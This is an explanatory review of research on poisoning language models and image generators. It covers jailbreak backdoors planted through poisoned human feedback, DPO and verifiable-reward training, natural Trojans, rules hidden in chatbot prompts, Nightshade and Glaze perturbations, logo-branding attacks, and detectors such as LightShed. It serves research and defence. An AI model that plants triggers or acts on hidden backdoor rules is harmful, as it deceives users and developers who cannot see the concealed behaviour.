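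The testers in these experiments worked for bounties. Experts outside that programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort, so the results for the final version are weak evidence of how it would perform against attackers that skilled. The classifiers also cover only the four kinds of weapon in the test, so they would add no protection beyond the model's own training against a jailbreak aimed at fraud, for example.

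## Cases that are both backdoor and jailbreak

A backdoor that switches off a model's refusals gives its owner a jailbreak that works only because somebody changed the model beforehand. Li and colleagues planted such backdoors by fine-tuning models on harmful answers, as did Souly and colleagues. An earlier attempt used a less direct method, human feedback.

### Poisoned human feedback

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies what a dishonest annotator could do. In its setup, each annotator writes a prompt, reads two responses and marks the less harmful one. The attacker adds a trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response instead. If the attack works, the reward model learns to score harmful responses higher whenever the trigger is present, and the language model then learns to write them.

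To simulate this, they altered part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and used it to train Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the smaller reward model gave the higher score to the response people had judged less harmful.

| Comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
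| None | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 |

With 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5%, the reward model scored the harmful response higher more than half the time when the trigger was present. If the trigger reversed every preference, accuracy would be about 26%, because the model's ordinary mistakes would become correct answers, so poisoning more than 5% of the comparisons could lower accuracy little further. Accuracy without the trigger never fell, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary comparisons would have noticed nothing wrong.

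The language model was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr gave the finished models 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and scored the responses with a clean reward model. In both model sizes, a backdoor that worked on all kinds of harmful requests appeared only when they poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. Poisoning prompts about a single harmful topic worked at 3%, but the effect carried over poorly to other topics.

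The main reason is that the attacker loses control once reinforcement learning begins. The attacker's prompts carry over to this stage, but the language model writes its own responses and the reward model scores them. The language model therefore has to produce a harmful response by itself before it can be rewarded for one. More poison makes this more likely, because it adds prompts on which the model might produce such a response and raises the score the reward model gives it. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that training on human feedback resists poisoning because it already has to tolerate wrong labels, as honest annotators often disagree.

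Two passes through data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass through data with 5%, even though the model saw more poisoned prompts in total. This suggests that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. But the reward model trained on 3% poison was also less corrupted, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rate. The dataset also stayed the same size throughout, so a fixed requirement of about 2,000 poisoned comparisons would fit the results as well as a fixed requirement of 5%.

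The attack also needs a developer who reuses the same prompts in both stages and doesn't check the labels. Having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the responses would make the attack harder. When 10% of the data was poisoned, the models' outputs may have revealed the attack. In the samples that Rando and Tramèr print, these models answered harmful requests that lacked the trigger with only an ellipsis, which a reward model may accept as safe but a human reader would find odd.

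### Other training methods

Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, so poisoned comparisons might affect the language model more easily. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons is enough to make a model respond harmfully to triggered prompts, but only if the attacker can train a clean version of the same model and use it to choose the most influential comparisons. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama-2-7B's responses to triggered prompts at 3.42 out of 5 after this attack. Random poisoning scored 2.26 at 0.5% and 3.43 at 4%. The influential comparisons for Llama hardly overlapped with those for Mistral and Gemma, so using a different model to choose them might not help much.

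An annotator who knows nothing about the model would still have to poison about 4% to 5% of the data, so the separate reward model can't be the only obstacle. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) suggests another. In an experiment where 10% of the comparisons favoured negative remarks about AI, two models learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. A possible explanation is that the training widens the gap between two responses, which a model can do without becoming likely to write the preferred one.

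Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers seems to be an easier target. The attacker doesn't have to corrupt a reward model, because a fixed rule checks the answer and ignores the rest of the response. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned tasks on which the model lost its reward if it refused. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics and the poisoned tasks, the attack success rate with the trigger rose from 13.9% to 67.1%. Training on the mathematics alone raised it only to 15.6%. As in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data.

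Guo and colleagues compared three ways of planting a backdoor and found human feedback the hardest to exploit. Supervised fine-tuning needed the fewest poisoned examples, but its backdoor generalized less well. With 200 examples for each method, a 3-billion-parameter model complied with 39% of unfamiliar kinds of harmful task after supervised fine-tuning and 82% after reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr likewise found that supervised fine-tuning on their poisoned data didn't produce a backdoor that worked on new topics. Li and colleagues got about 90% compliance from fine-tuning alone, but they tested on requests held out from the same dataset they trained on.

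Poisoning the pretraining data was the least successful approach. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Three attacks still had measurable effects afterwards: a backdoor that produced gibberish, one that revealed the user's prompt, and a bias in comparisons that needed no trigger. The backdoor for harmful compliance did not make the models measurably less safe. Its trigger still changed their output, often into incoherent text, so the later training had not fully removed it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, in which case a more capable model might have been more vulnerable.

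### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A model can also learn something like a trigger from data that nobody has tampered with. The final TrojAI report by Reese and colleagues has a chapter on these "natural Trojans" in language models, but the chapter's experiments examine only planted backdoors and leave natural ones to future work.

The experiments measure attention to the trigger. In each of two poisoned versions of Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion weights, a different ordinary word triggered a condescending tone. Over five prompts for each trigger, the word received more attention in the model poisoned with it than in a clean model or the other poisoned one. The chapter also reports strong attention to the trigger in a Llama-2 model poisoned through human feedback. That evidence is weaker because it comes from a single request, has no clean model for comparison, and adds up the attention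 to the seven pieces into which the tokenizer split the trigger. In any case, someone looking for a natural Trojan wouldn't know which word to examine.

The programme did look for natural weaknesses in image classifiers. One clean model's accuracy on pictures of military facilities depended strongly on the time of day and the map zone. The analysis picked the largest differences from many time windows and map zones, which exaggerates them, but at more than 14 standard deviations they are too large to be chance. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) had already reported natural counterparts of most planted backdoors, in text classifiers as well as image models. A natural trigger made one normally trained image classifier label every test picture of a cat as a bird.

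The most detailed evidence for language models concerns those that work with computer code. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, applied trigger inversion to models that they had trained on clean data. The method looks for the inserted text t that minimises

average over x of L(f(x + t), y)

where x is a clean piece of code, f(x + t) is the model's prediction after the insertion, y is the label under investigation, and L is large when the model gives that label a low probability. Nothing in the formula refers to poison, so the search can find natural triggers as well as planted ones.

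Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers were common across 44 combinations of model, task and target label. The models ranged from small ones such as CodeBERT to GPT-3.5. The triggers were typically ordinary names in the code that happened to occur more often with one label in the training data. They changed predictions less reliably than planted triggers but were harder to detect from the model's internal activity, where inputs with natural triggers looked much like clean inputs. Changing the training procedure made little difference, which supports the view that bias in the data was an important cause.

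A planted backdoor has a trigger that its owner can keep secret, but anyone with similar data may be able to find a natural backdoor. In the code experiments, the same trigger often worked on different models trained on the same dataset, so an attacker could search for a trigger on a private copy and then use it on another model. An attacker who plants a backdoor can also choose what it does, while one who finds a natural backdoor can only exploit a mistake the model already learned from its data.

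Chen and colleagues also distinguish natural triggers from adversarial perturbations, which an attacker optimises to cause errors and which need not resemble anything in the training data. But trigger inversion also uses optimisation, so a string it finds could be of either kind, and telling which requires checking the training data for a matching pattern. In chat models, the difference between a natural trigger and a jailbreak is even smaller. If an ordinary phrase made a cleanly trained model stop refusing, most researchers would call it a jailbreak.

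### Backdoors written into the prompt

Some attacks called backdoors don't change the model's weights. BadChain, which is in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, puts its rule in the worked examples that come before a question. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also lists an attack through worked examples as a backdoor. The paper's own attack combines a planted backdoor with prompt injection.

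Someone can also hide a rule in a customised chatbot, which is often an ordinary model with instructions that the software puts before every conversation. Suppose the instructions tell it to recommend one brand of printer whenever a user mentions working from home. Users who can't see the instructions will find that the chatbot behaves normally until they mention working from home, just as if somebody had poisoned the model.

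The best argument for calling a rule outside the model's weights a backdoor is that the behaviour is deliberate, hidden and tied to a trigger, and that the user is dealing with the whole product, not just the model. Ordinary tests would miss the rule just as they miss a backdoor in the weights.

One argument against calling this case a backdoor is that *You Are the Trigger* (2026) defines a backdoor attack as one that implants a rule in the target model, and the printer company has not done that. Its chatbot follows instructions as its developers intended, and the same model is harmless in anyone else's product. A defender can easily find the rule by reading the full prompt, but not by scanning the weights.

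It seems more accurate to say that the backdoor is in the product rather than the model. Calling these attacks jailbreaks would be no more accurate unless they also get the model to break a safety rule, which wrong arithmetic and printer recommendations do not. The steering vectors in the same benchmark fit the term "backdoor" less well than BadChain does, because a vector needs no trigger in the input and affects every response while it is switched on.

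### Telling the cases apart

The most informative test is to try the same input on a clean model trained in the same way. Let A_p be the attack success rate of the poisoned model and A_c that of the clean one, with t for prompts that contain the trigger and 0 for the same prompts without it. The total effect then has two parts:

planted part = A_p(t) − A_c(t)

prompt part = A_c(t) − A_c(0)

None of an ordinary jailbreak's effect comes from something planted in the model. Almost all of the effect of Rando and Tramèr's backdoor does, because adding the trigger didn't make an unpoisoned model more harmful.

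The backdoor of Guo and colleagues is partly a jailbreak, because its trigger is a long set of instructions that weakly jailbreaks even the original model. On JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the trigger raised the original Qwen2.5-7B's compliance from 2% to 18%, while the poisoned model with the trigger complied with 59% of requests. The prompt therefore accounts for 16 percentage points and the poisoning for 41. On HarmBench, the figures are 8 and 33.5. (The original model can stand in for the clean one here because clean training barely changed the result.) The prompt's contribution is uncertain, since under a second scoring method the trigger slightly lowered compliance on JailbreakBench. Under both methods, most of the effect came from the poisoning.

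Finding the cause of a natural Trojan requires a different control, a model trained on data without the suspected bias. A second model trained on the same clean data will probably have the same weakness, which shows that nobody planted it but doesn't identify the cause.

Another test is whether the behaviour depends on one specific feature. Many jailbreaks still work after rewording, while the language-switching models of Souly and colleagues did not switch when given text that only resembled their trigger. But this test can mislead, because some jailbreaks are odd strings that stop working if a few characters change, and some backdoors are also set off by text other than their trigger.

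One contest shows how hard it can be to tell a backdoor trigger from a jailbreak. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) poisoned five Llama-2 models through human feedback and challenged teams to find the triggers. On one model, two teams found strings that made the responses more harmful than the planted trigger did, although only one is counted in the report's text. That string shared no token with the trigger. The team that found it had searched for text that made the model's usual refusal less likely, which is also a way to find jailbreaks. The string may have activated the backdoor by another route, or it may have been a jailbreak that would also work on a clean model. Random strings also made some of the models' responses more harmful, though much less so than the triggers did.

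Retraining is the least decisive test because safety training can weaken both jailbreaks and backdoors. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* that a defence cut an older backdoor's success rate from 97.1% to 14.4%, but that attackers can build backdoors that survive such defences. A more useful test is to keep the trigger and remove the worked examples or standing instructions from the prompt. If the behaviour stops, the rule that produced it was in the prompt. Deleting the trigger is less informative because it stops almost any backdoor for that request.

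| Case | Does a clean model do it? | Does it depend on one feature? | What removes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned human feedback | No | Mostly, but other strings may work | Further training, sometimes |
| Poisoned tasks with checkable answers | Perhaps slightly | Mostly, a long set of instructions | Existing defences helped little |
| Natural Trojan | Yes, if its data has the same bias | Often, but several words may work | Unlearning, once someone finds the trigger |
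| Rule in the prompt | Yes, with the same prompt | Yes | Deleting the rule |
| Ordinary jailbreak | Yes | Usually not | Safety training that covers it, in part |

When a strange string makes a model comply with harmful requests, someone who has only the finished model may be unable to tell whether the string is a backdoor trigger or a jailbreak. They can vary the prompt, but can't train a clean copy for comparison without the original data. Looking inside the model may not help either, since jailbreaks weaken the refusal direction and triggers may have a similar effect. The user should block the string in either case, but if somebody planted the weakness, the user also has reason to distrust everything else from the same supplier.

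## How image generators are poisoned

Backdoors and jailbreaks both depend on what somebody puts in the prompt. Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, instead slightly changes a picture before its owner publishes it. If enough of these pictures end up in an image generator's training data, the generator draws the wrong thing even when the prompt is ordinary, such as a request for a dog. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes the method both as an attack and as a way for artists to discourage companies from training on their work without permission.

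### Concept sparsity

To change what an image generator produces for "dog", an attacker only has to outweigh the pictures that teach the model about dogs. Shan and colleagues use the term "concept sparsity" for the small share of training data behind any one concept. The full training set contains hundreds of millions of captioned pictures or more, so poisoning even 1% of it would take millions of pictures. Earlier attacks on image classifiers needed between 5% and 20% of the training data.

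In LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of about 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns in the captions each appear with fewer than 0.04% of the pictures. "Dog" appears with about 0.1%. Pictures of related concepts, such as "puppy" and "wolf" for "dog", also influence what the model draws. When these are counted too, more than 92% of concepts each have less than 0.2% of the pictures. Attacks worked better on concepts with fewer pictures, and this wider count predicted their success more accurately than the count of single words.

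Even these small shares amount to many pictures, since 0.1% of 600 million is 600,000. Shan and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that a typical concept has thousands of training pictures. That fits the smallest model in their experiments, which they trained themselves on a million pictures, but it is often too low by a factor of a hundred or more for a generator trained on the whole dataset.

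### Mismatched captions

The simplest way to corrupt an image generator's concept of a dog is to publish pictures of cats with captions about dogs. A generator trained on enough of these pairs will produce cats when prompted for dogs.

Shan and colleagues tested this on 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles) in four models. They trained one model from scratch on a million captioned pictures. They took trained versions of the other three (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) and trained them further on 100,000 new pictures, as companies often do to update a generator. They then prompted the models for these concepts and checked whether the pictures showed them, using CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, and ratings from people recruited online.

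In the model trained from scratch, the average concept had 2,260 related clean pictures. With 500 mismatched pairs, the attack succeeded 77% of the time when measured with CLIP and 82% when judged by people. With 1,000 pairs, those rates were 92% and 98%. The three finished models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 pictures, but the attack still succeeded about 85% of the time with 750 pairs and more than 90% with 1,000. Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style affects the whole picture and an object fills only part of it.

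This attack is easy to catch because the captions are visibly wrong. People who build these datasets already tend to discard pairs whose picture and caption don't match. In the researchers' test, a filter for such mismatches found 89% of the mismatched pairs and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones.

### Nightshade's altered pictures

Nightshade slightly changes a real, accurately captioned picture of a dog so that a generator will process it much as it would process a picture of a cat. This is possible because most current generators learn from a compressed version of each picture rather than directly from its pixels. A network called a feature extractor first turns the picture into a shorter list of numbers, its features, and the diffusion model learns from those. Two pictures that look different to a person can have similar features.

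For each picture x, Nightshade looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

D(F(x + δ), F(xₐ)), subject to ‖δ‖ < p

Here F is the feature extractor, xₐ is a typical picture of the wrong concept (the "anchor"), and D measures the distance between two sets of features. The term ‖δ‖ estimates how visible the change is to a person, and p is the largest change the attacker will accept. The program brings the dog picture's features as close as it can to the cat picture's while the picture still looks like the same dog. The caption is "dog", which will look correct to anyone who compares it with the picture.

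Nightshade needs so few pictures because its poison is consistent. Ordinary pictures of dogs vary in breed, pose and background, and their captions mention many other things, so they push the model's weights in slightly different directions and their effects partly cancel out. Nightshade's pictures push the weights in nearly the same direction, because all the anchors are typical pictures of one concept and the captions concentrate on the word under attack. The perturbation hides the attack but doesn't explain the small number. When Shan and colleagues perturbed pictures with Glaze, an earlier tool of theirs, they needed about 800, hardly fewer than with mismatched captions.

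### Tests on four models

About 100 altered pictures were enough to change what each of the four models drew for a concept. With 50, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time, and with 200, more than 84%. Unpoisoned models failed the same test less than 8% of the time, so the poison caused nearly all of these failures. Many of the pictures that passed the test were also poor, because CLIP might still recognise a dog with six legs. With 50 altered pictures in the training data, people considered only 20% of the pictures that passed usable.

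In these tests, the researchers prepared the poison with the same model they attacked. An artist usually won't know which model a company is training, so the researchers also tried every other pairing of the four models. With 200 altered pictures, the success rates ranged from 72% to 90%. Longer and more varied prompts made little difference.

The damage also spread to related words. The table shows attack success rates on Stable Diffusion XL, in per cent, for concepts at different distances from the poisoned one. The distances come from the network that encodes the prompts, which places synonyms close together.

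| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 altered pictures | 200 altered pictures | 300 altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85 | 96 | 97 |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76 | 94 | 96 |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69 | 79 | 88 |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22 | 36 | 55 |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The rates in the last row are no higher than an unpoisoned model's error rate, so the poison did not affect distant concepts. But a user whose model draws cats for "dog" can't avoid the problem by asking for a puppy. The damage can also spread to concepts related only by subject. Poisoning "fantasy art" corrupted pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy painter, even when the prompt didn't mention fantasy. In a larger test with 195 artists, poisoning an art style with 200 pictures made the models fail at least 91% of the time on prompts that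 named only an artist who worked in that style.

### How much poison a concept needs

Clean pictures of a concept compete with the altered ones. Shan and colleagues measured this in the model trained from scratch by adding more clean pictures related to the target. The number of altered pictures needed for a 90% success rate grew in proportion, and averaged about 2% of the related clean pictures. For a concept with 2,260 of them, that is

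0.02 × 2,260 ≈ 45

This figure is probably a little low, since 50 altered pictures gave success rates of only 70% to 80% in the main tests. Either way, the number of altered pictures has to grow with the amount of clean data, whereas simple backdoors in language models need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents.

The next table applies the 2% figure to a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic. The shares come from Shan and colleagues and include related concepts.

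| Concept | Share of the dataset | Related clean pictures | Altered pictures needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| Fantasy | 0.047% | 282,000 | 5,640 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,480 |
| Face | 0.85% | 5.1 million | 102,000 |
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

Nobody has tested whether the proportion holds at this scale, so the last column is only a rough guide. If it does hold, a large group of fantasy artists might be able to poison "dragon", but no group is likely to be able to poison "portrait". The artists would also have to publish more pictures than the table shows, because the company's software won't collect all of them. Nightshade therefore seems best suited to a narrow concept whose owner publishes many of the pictures. Shan and colleagues give the example of Disney treating its pictures of Cinderella.

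About 100 altered pictures were enough to poison finished models, far fewer than the 2% figure would suggest. Those models had learned each concept from 986,000 pictures on average, and 2% of that is nearly 20,000. The likely reason is that the poison's effect depended mainly on its share of the pictures in the update. If 0.1% of captions mention a dog, an update with 100,000 clean pictures contains about 100 dog pictures, so adding 100 altered ones would mean that half of the update's "dog" pictures were poisoned. Updating a model on many more pictures would presumably dilute the poison, but the experiments don't show by how much.

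Stopping the attack doesn't quickly undo its effects. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 altered pictures, then trained it further on 200,000 clean ones. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time. But only a few hundred of the clean pictures would have shown the poisoned concept or anything close to it, so this was a weak test of whether clean data can reverse the poisoning.

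### Collapse after many attacks

Separate attacks can coexist in one model. Shan and colleagues poisoned a model so that "dog" produced cats and "fantasy art" produced impressionism. When they used both terms in one prompt, the model drew a cat in a roughly impressionist style.

Attacks on enough separate concepts damage the whole model, including concepts that nobody has targeted. Researchers picked nouns at random and attacked each one in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 altered pictures. After 250 attacks, a score for how well pictures match their prompts had fallen from 0.33 to 0.24. FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, had risen from 15.0 to 39.6. Both scores were worse than those of a generator from 2017, which scored 0.26 and 35.5. After 500 attacks, the scores were 0.21 and 47.4, close to the 0.20 and 49.4 of random noise. The researchers suggest, but didn't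 test, that different concepts share coarse features, such as the rough shape of a medium-sized animal, and that many attacks together corrupt these features.

The collapse took 25,000 altered pictures, 100 for each of the 250 attacks. According to the paper's main text, the updates also contained 100,000 clean pictures, so a fifth of the training data was poisoned. (An appendix gives 50,000, which would make it a third.) The paper itself treats having to poison 20% of the data as unrealistic when it discusses older attacks. The model trained from scratch is better evidence, because it deteriorated to a similar degree after 500 attacks, when just under 5% of its data was poisoned. But a company would certainly notice a generator this bad, and could go back to the previous version.

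### Filters in the original tests

Shan and colleagues also tried several defenses against the altered pictures. A filter for pictures that were unusually hard for the model to learn caught 47% of them, as did the check for mismatched captions, which had worked well against the simple attack. Both wrongly flagged 10% of clean pictures. Having another model write new captions hardly helped, because the new captions usually still named the poisoned concept or a related one.

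The filters did badly partly because the researchers used 300 altered pictures per concept, about three times as many as the attack needs. Removing 47% of them leaves 159, which is still more than the attack needs. If the attacker had started with 100, the same filter would have left 53, still enough for a success rate of roughly 70% to 80%. A filter has to remove nearly all of the altered pictures to be much use, and none of the filters tested came close.

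### Glaze

Glaze, which the same laboratory first released in March 2023, also perturbs pictures, but to prevent generators from copying an artist's style. A copier can download about 20 of the artist's works and fine-tune an open generator on them, which takes less than 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card, according to Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*. Glaze produces a version of each picture in another style, then perturbs the original until its features resemble those of that version, so a model fine-tuned on the perturbed pictures learns the wrong style.

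The researchers asked professional artists to judge the results, and 93% rated the protection as successful. The figure was 87% when an artist had treated only a quarter of their online work.

Glaze interferes with one person's attempt to copy one artist, without affecting the original generator. It works best when most of the pictures in the small training set have been altered with it. The University of Chicago team warns that it does little to protect styles that generators already reproduce well, such as impressionism. Nightshade relies on a few altered pictures mixed in with many clean ones, and if it succeeds, everyone who uses the generator gets the wrong pictures.

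### Triggers, logos and add-on models

Other attacks on image generators are backdoors activated by a trigger in the prompt. Nightshade lists several and points out that they require more of the attacker. Some involve changing the training procedure, and one involves poisoning half of the dataset.

*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to advertise a brand without any trigger. The attacker adds a company's logo to pictures in a dataset, for example on a backpack or a wall, and leaves the captions unchanged. Since no caption mentions the logo, the model doesn't tie it to any word and learns to include it in pictures generally. A user who asks for a backpack on a sunny hill may then get a backpack with the logo on it.

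The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on two datasets, one of varied, high-quality pictures and one of tarot cards. They used logos that the original model couldn't draw, so the logos could hardly have appeared by chance. When every training picture contained the logo, it appeared in 45% of new pictures from the model trained on varied pictures and 40% from the model trained on tarot cards. When a quarter of the training pictures contained it, the rates were 10.5% and 14%. The new pictures matched their prompts about as well as before.

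The attack needs far more poisoned pictures without a trigger. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only on pictures of backpacks and then asked for backpacks, a poison rate of 5% produced a logo rate of 48.5%. That is slightly higher than the rate they got without a trigger when they poisoned every picture. Few people could supply a quarter of a generator's pretraining data, so the realistic danger is that someone downloads a complete poisoned dataset for fine-tuning, which is the scenario in the paper.

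Jang and colleagues describe Nightshade as a trigger-based method because it affects only prompts about a particular subject. Shan and colleagues say it needs no trigger because its victims write everyday prompts. The second description fits better, since the attacker wants the model to generate incorrect images of an ordinary subject, such as dogs.

Detecting Silent Branding also requires a different kind of filter. The logos are plainly visible, but each one looks natural in its picture. Human reviewers who checked pictures one at a time rejected few of them. When the researchers showed GPT-4o many pictures together, it could spot the repeated logo.

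Attackers can also tamper with the small add-on models that people download to give a generator a new character or style. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Customization under Fire* that hidden behaviour in an add-on can persist after users combine it with other add-ons and share the result. This is model poisoning, so inspecting training pictures would not help someone who downloads one.

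### The case for poisoning as protection

Nightshade's makers argue that artists have few other defences. A website's owner can ask companies not to collect its pictures, but nothing forces them to comply, and the owner usually can't tell whether they did. Lawsuits and new regulations take years. In *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (Keegan, 2023), Shawn Shan, who led the work, said that poison that is hard to separate from good data gives companies a reason to work with artists. Shan also confirmed that the tool can't affect pictures companies have already collected.

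The Nightshade team has told critics that its aim is "not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that paying for licences becomes a real alternative, DailyAI reports. By that standard, Nightshade could succeed without ruining a generator. But if companies can cheaply find the altered pictures and discard or repair them, they have little reason to pay for licences.

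Shan and colleagues, who made Nightshade, argue that if a company detects the altered pictures and leaves them out, the tool has still worked as a "do not train" label that the company has to obey for its own good. This is reasonable, but it describes a different use of the tool. An artist who only wants to keep pictures out of training would want them to be easy to detect. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* instead advises artists not to mark their pictures as treated, because companies would filter out marked pictures and the poison would fail.

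### The challenge from Hönig and colleagues

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but not Nightshade. They acted as a forger who wants to imitate an artist's style but has only protected pictures by that artist.

Researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. People recruited online then compared pairs of imitations, one from a model trained on protected pictures and one from a model trained on unprotected ones. They would prefer the imitation from the model trained on protected pictures about 50% of the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

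With Glaze, people preferred the imitation of protected art 30% of the time, even though the forger had not tried to remove the protection. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze evaluation implies a figure of at most 10%. The main difference seems to be that Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned with a different standard program. When they cleaned the pictures with ordinary image tools before fine-tuning, the best method raised the figure for the median artist above 40% for all three protections. This method worked about equally well on historical and contemporary artists.

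The study covered only ten artists, the protection held up much better for some than for others, and the judges weren't artists. Hönig and colleagues had wanted artists as judges, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that might show their protection tools to be weak. The researchers argue that ordinary viewers' opinions matter too, because they are the people who might buy an imitation.

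They also argue more generally, without relying on these percentages, that a protection has to withstand methods that don't exist yet. An artist has to choose it before publishing and can't change it once someone has downloaded the picture. The forger can then wait for better tools, try several and keep whichever works.

### The makers' replies

The University of Chicago team confirmed much of this in its own tests, where the cleaning method had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. The team objected that the method also destroys details of the art, especially in faces and heavily textured pictures. It later said that the researchers' own code produced better pictures than the team's first attempt to reproduce the method, which weakens the objection somewhat. The team also released Glaze 2.1, which is more resistant.

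The team had made similar objections to an earlier cleaning method, IMPRESS. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) reported that it did badly on contemporary artists and on art with smooth surfaces. The newer method does best on smooth art and worst on textured art. Each reply is reasonable alone, but together they suggest that a forger who can choose between methods would do badly on fewer kinds of art than either reply implies.

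The main disagreement is about what to advise artists. Glaze's makers take Hönig and colleagues to be saying that imperfect protection is worse than none, and reply that virus scanners and spam filters are useful even though attackers keep finding ways past them. The comparison holds for new work, which an artist can treat with the latest version of Glaze. But a new version can't protect a picture that a forger has already saved, whereas an updated virus scanner protects a computer from then on. Artists can treat their old pictures again and replace them online, as the makers suggest, but earlier copies may survive in archives.

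Hönig and colleagues make a slightly narrower claim, warning that weak protection can mislead artists into publishing work they would otherwise have held back. This is plausible, since in the survey for the Glaze paper, 53% of the artists who posted work online expected to reduce or remove it because of AI imitation, or had already done so. If they stay online because they trust Glaze, they keep an important way to find customers, but the tool may not reduce their risk of being imitated by much. Scientific American describes an artist who finds some comfort in such tools, while experts warn that they are no long-term solution. Glaze's makers also call it "not a permanent solution", so the two sides disagree less about the facts than about what to advise artists.

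These results don't apply directly to Nightshade. A forger can spend time on 20 pictures, but a company would have to process hundreds of millions. Nightshade also doesn't have to protect every picture, because it works if enough poisoned ones remain in the training data.

### LightShed

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a network to recognise the perturbation that Nightshade adds to pictures. Anyone can download Nightshade, so they could produce as many altered pictures as they needed for training. On test pictures, the network detected 99.98% of those treated with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones. It can also estimate the perturbation and subtract it, which makes the picture usable for training again.

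This detection rate is far better than the 47% that the filters in the original Nightshade tests caught. If 0.02% of altered pictures escape, an attacker who wants 100 of them in the training data would have to get about 500,000 screened. The detection rate is probably lower on real collections, which are messier than a test set, but it could be much lower and still defeat most attacks on a single concept. False alarms would also matter less here than in a search for backdoored models, because a company could wrongly discard 0.1% of 600 million pictures, or 600,000, and hardly notice.

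*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) helps explain why detection works so well. The perturbations have a regular structure that follows the content of the picture, which makes them hard for people to see but easy for a trained network to recognise. Using Glaze and Nightshade on the same picture made the structure more detectable. According to the user guide, artists can combine the two tools, but the tools interfere with each other.

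Part of the makers' case still holds despite LightShed. A company that discards every picture the detector flags is doing what the artist wanted, whatever its reasons. But a company that removes the perturbation can train on the picture, and then Nightshade has neither poisoned the model nor kept the picture out of its training data. Shan, Wu and colleagues suggest in their reply about IMPRESS that removing Glaze might violate US copyright law, which prohibits people from getting around technical measures that control access to protected works. They present this as an open question, and the same question would arise for Nightshade.

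The makers could also change Nightshade so that the present detector fails, but as long as they offer the program to the public, anyone can produce new examples and retrain the detector. Pictures that artists have already published would keep the old perturbation. There may be very many of these pictures, since the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, says people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times by June 2025. The LightShed researchers say they want to help develop stronger protections, and they share their code only for research. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image models can also defeat protections of this kind.

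### Damage to commercial generators

No published study has documented damage to a commercial image generator from Nightshade. All the successful attacks described here were experiments on models that the researchers trained or fine-tuned themselves. Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing the paper, so these companies had time to prepare.

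The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no damage has occurred. Companies rarely describe their training data in detail and have little reason to announce that somebody poisoned it. If a generator drew strange dragons, an outsider couldn't easily tell whether altered pictures were the cause, because they would need to compare it with a second model trained without those pictures. A company could also find the problem during testing and fix it before release.

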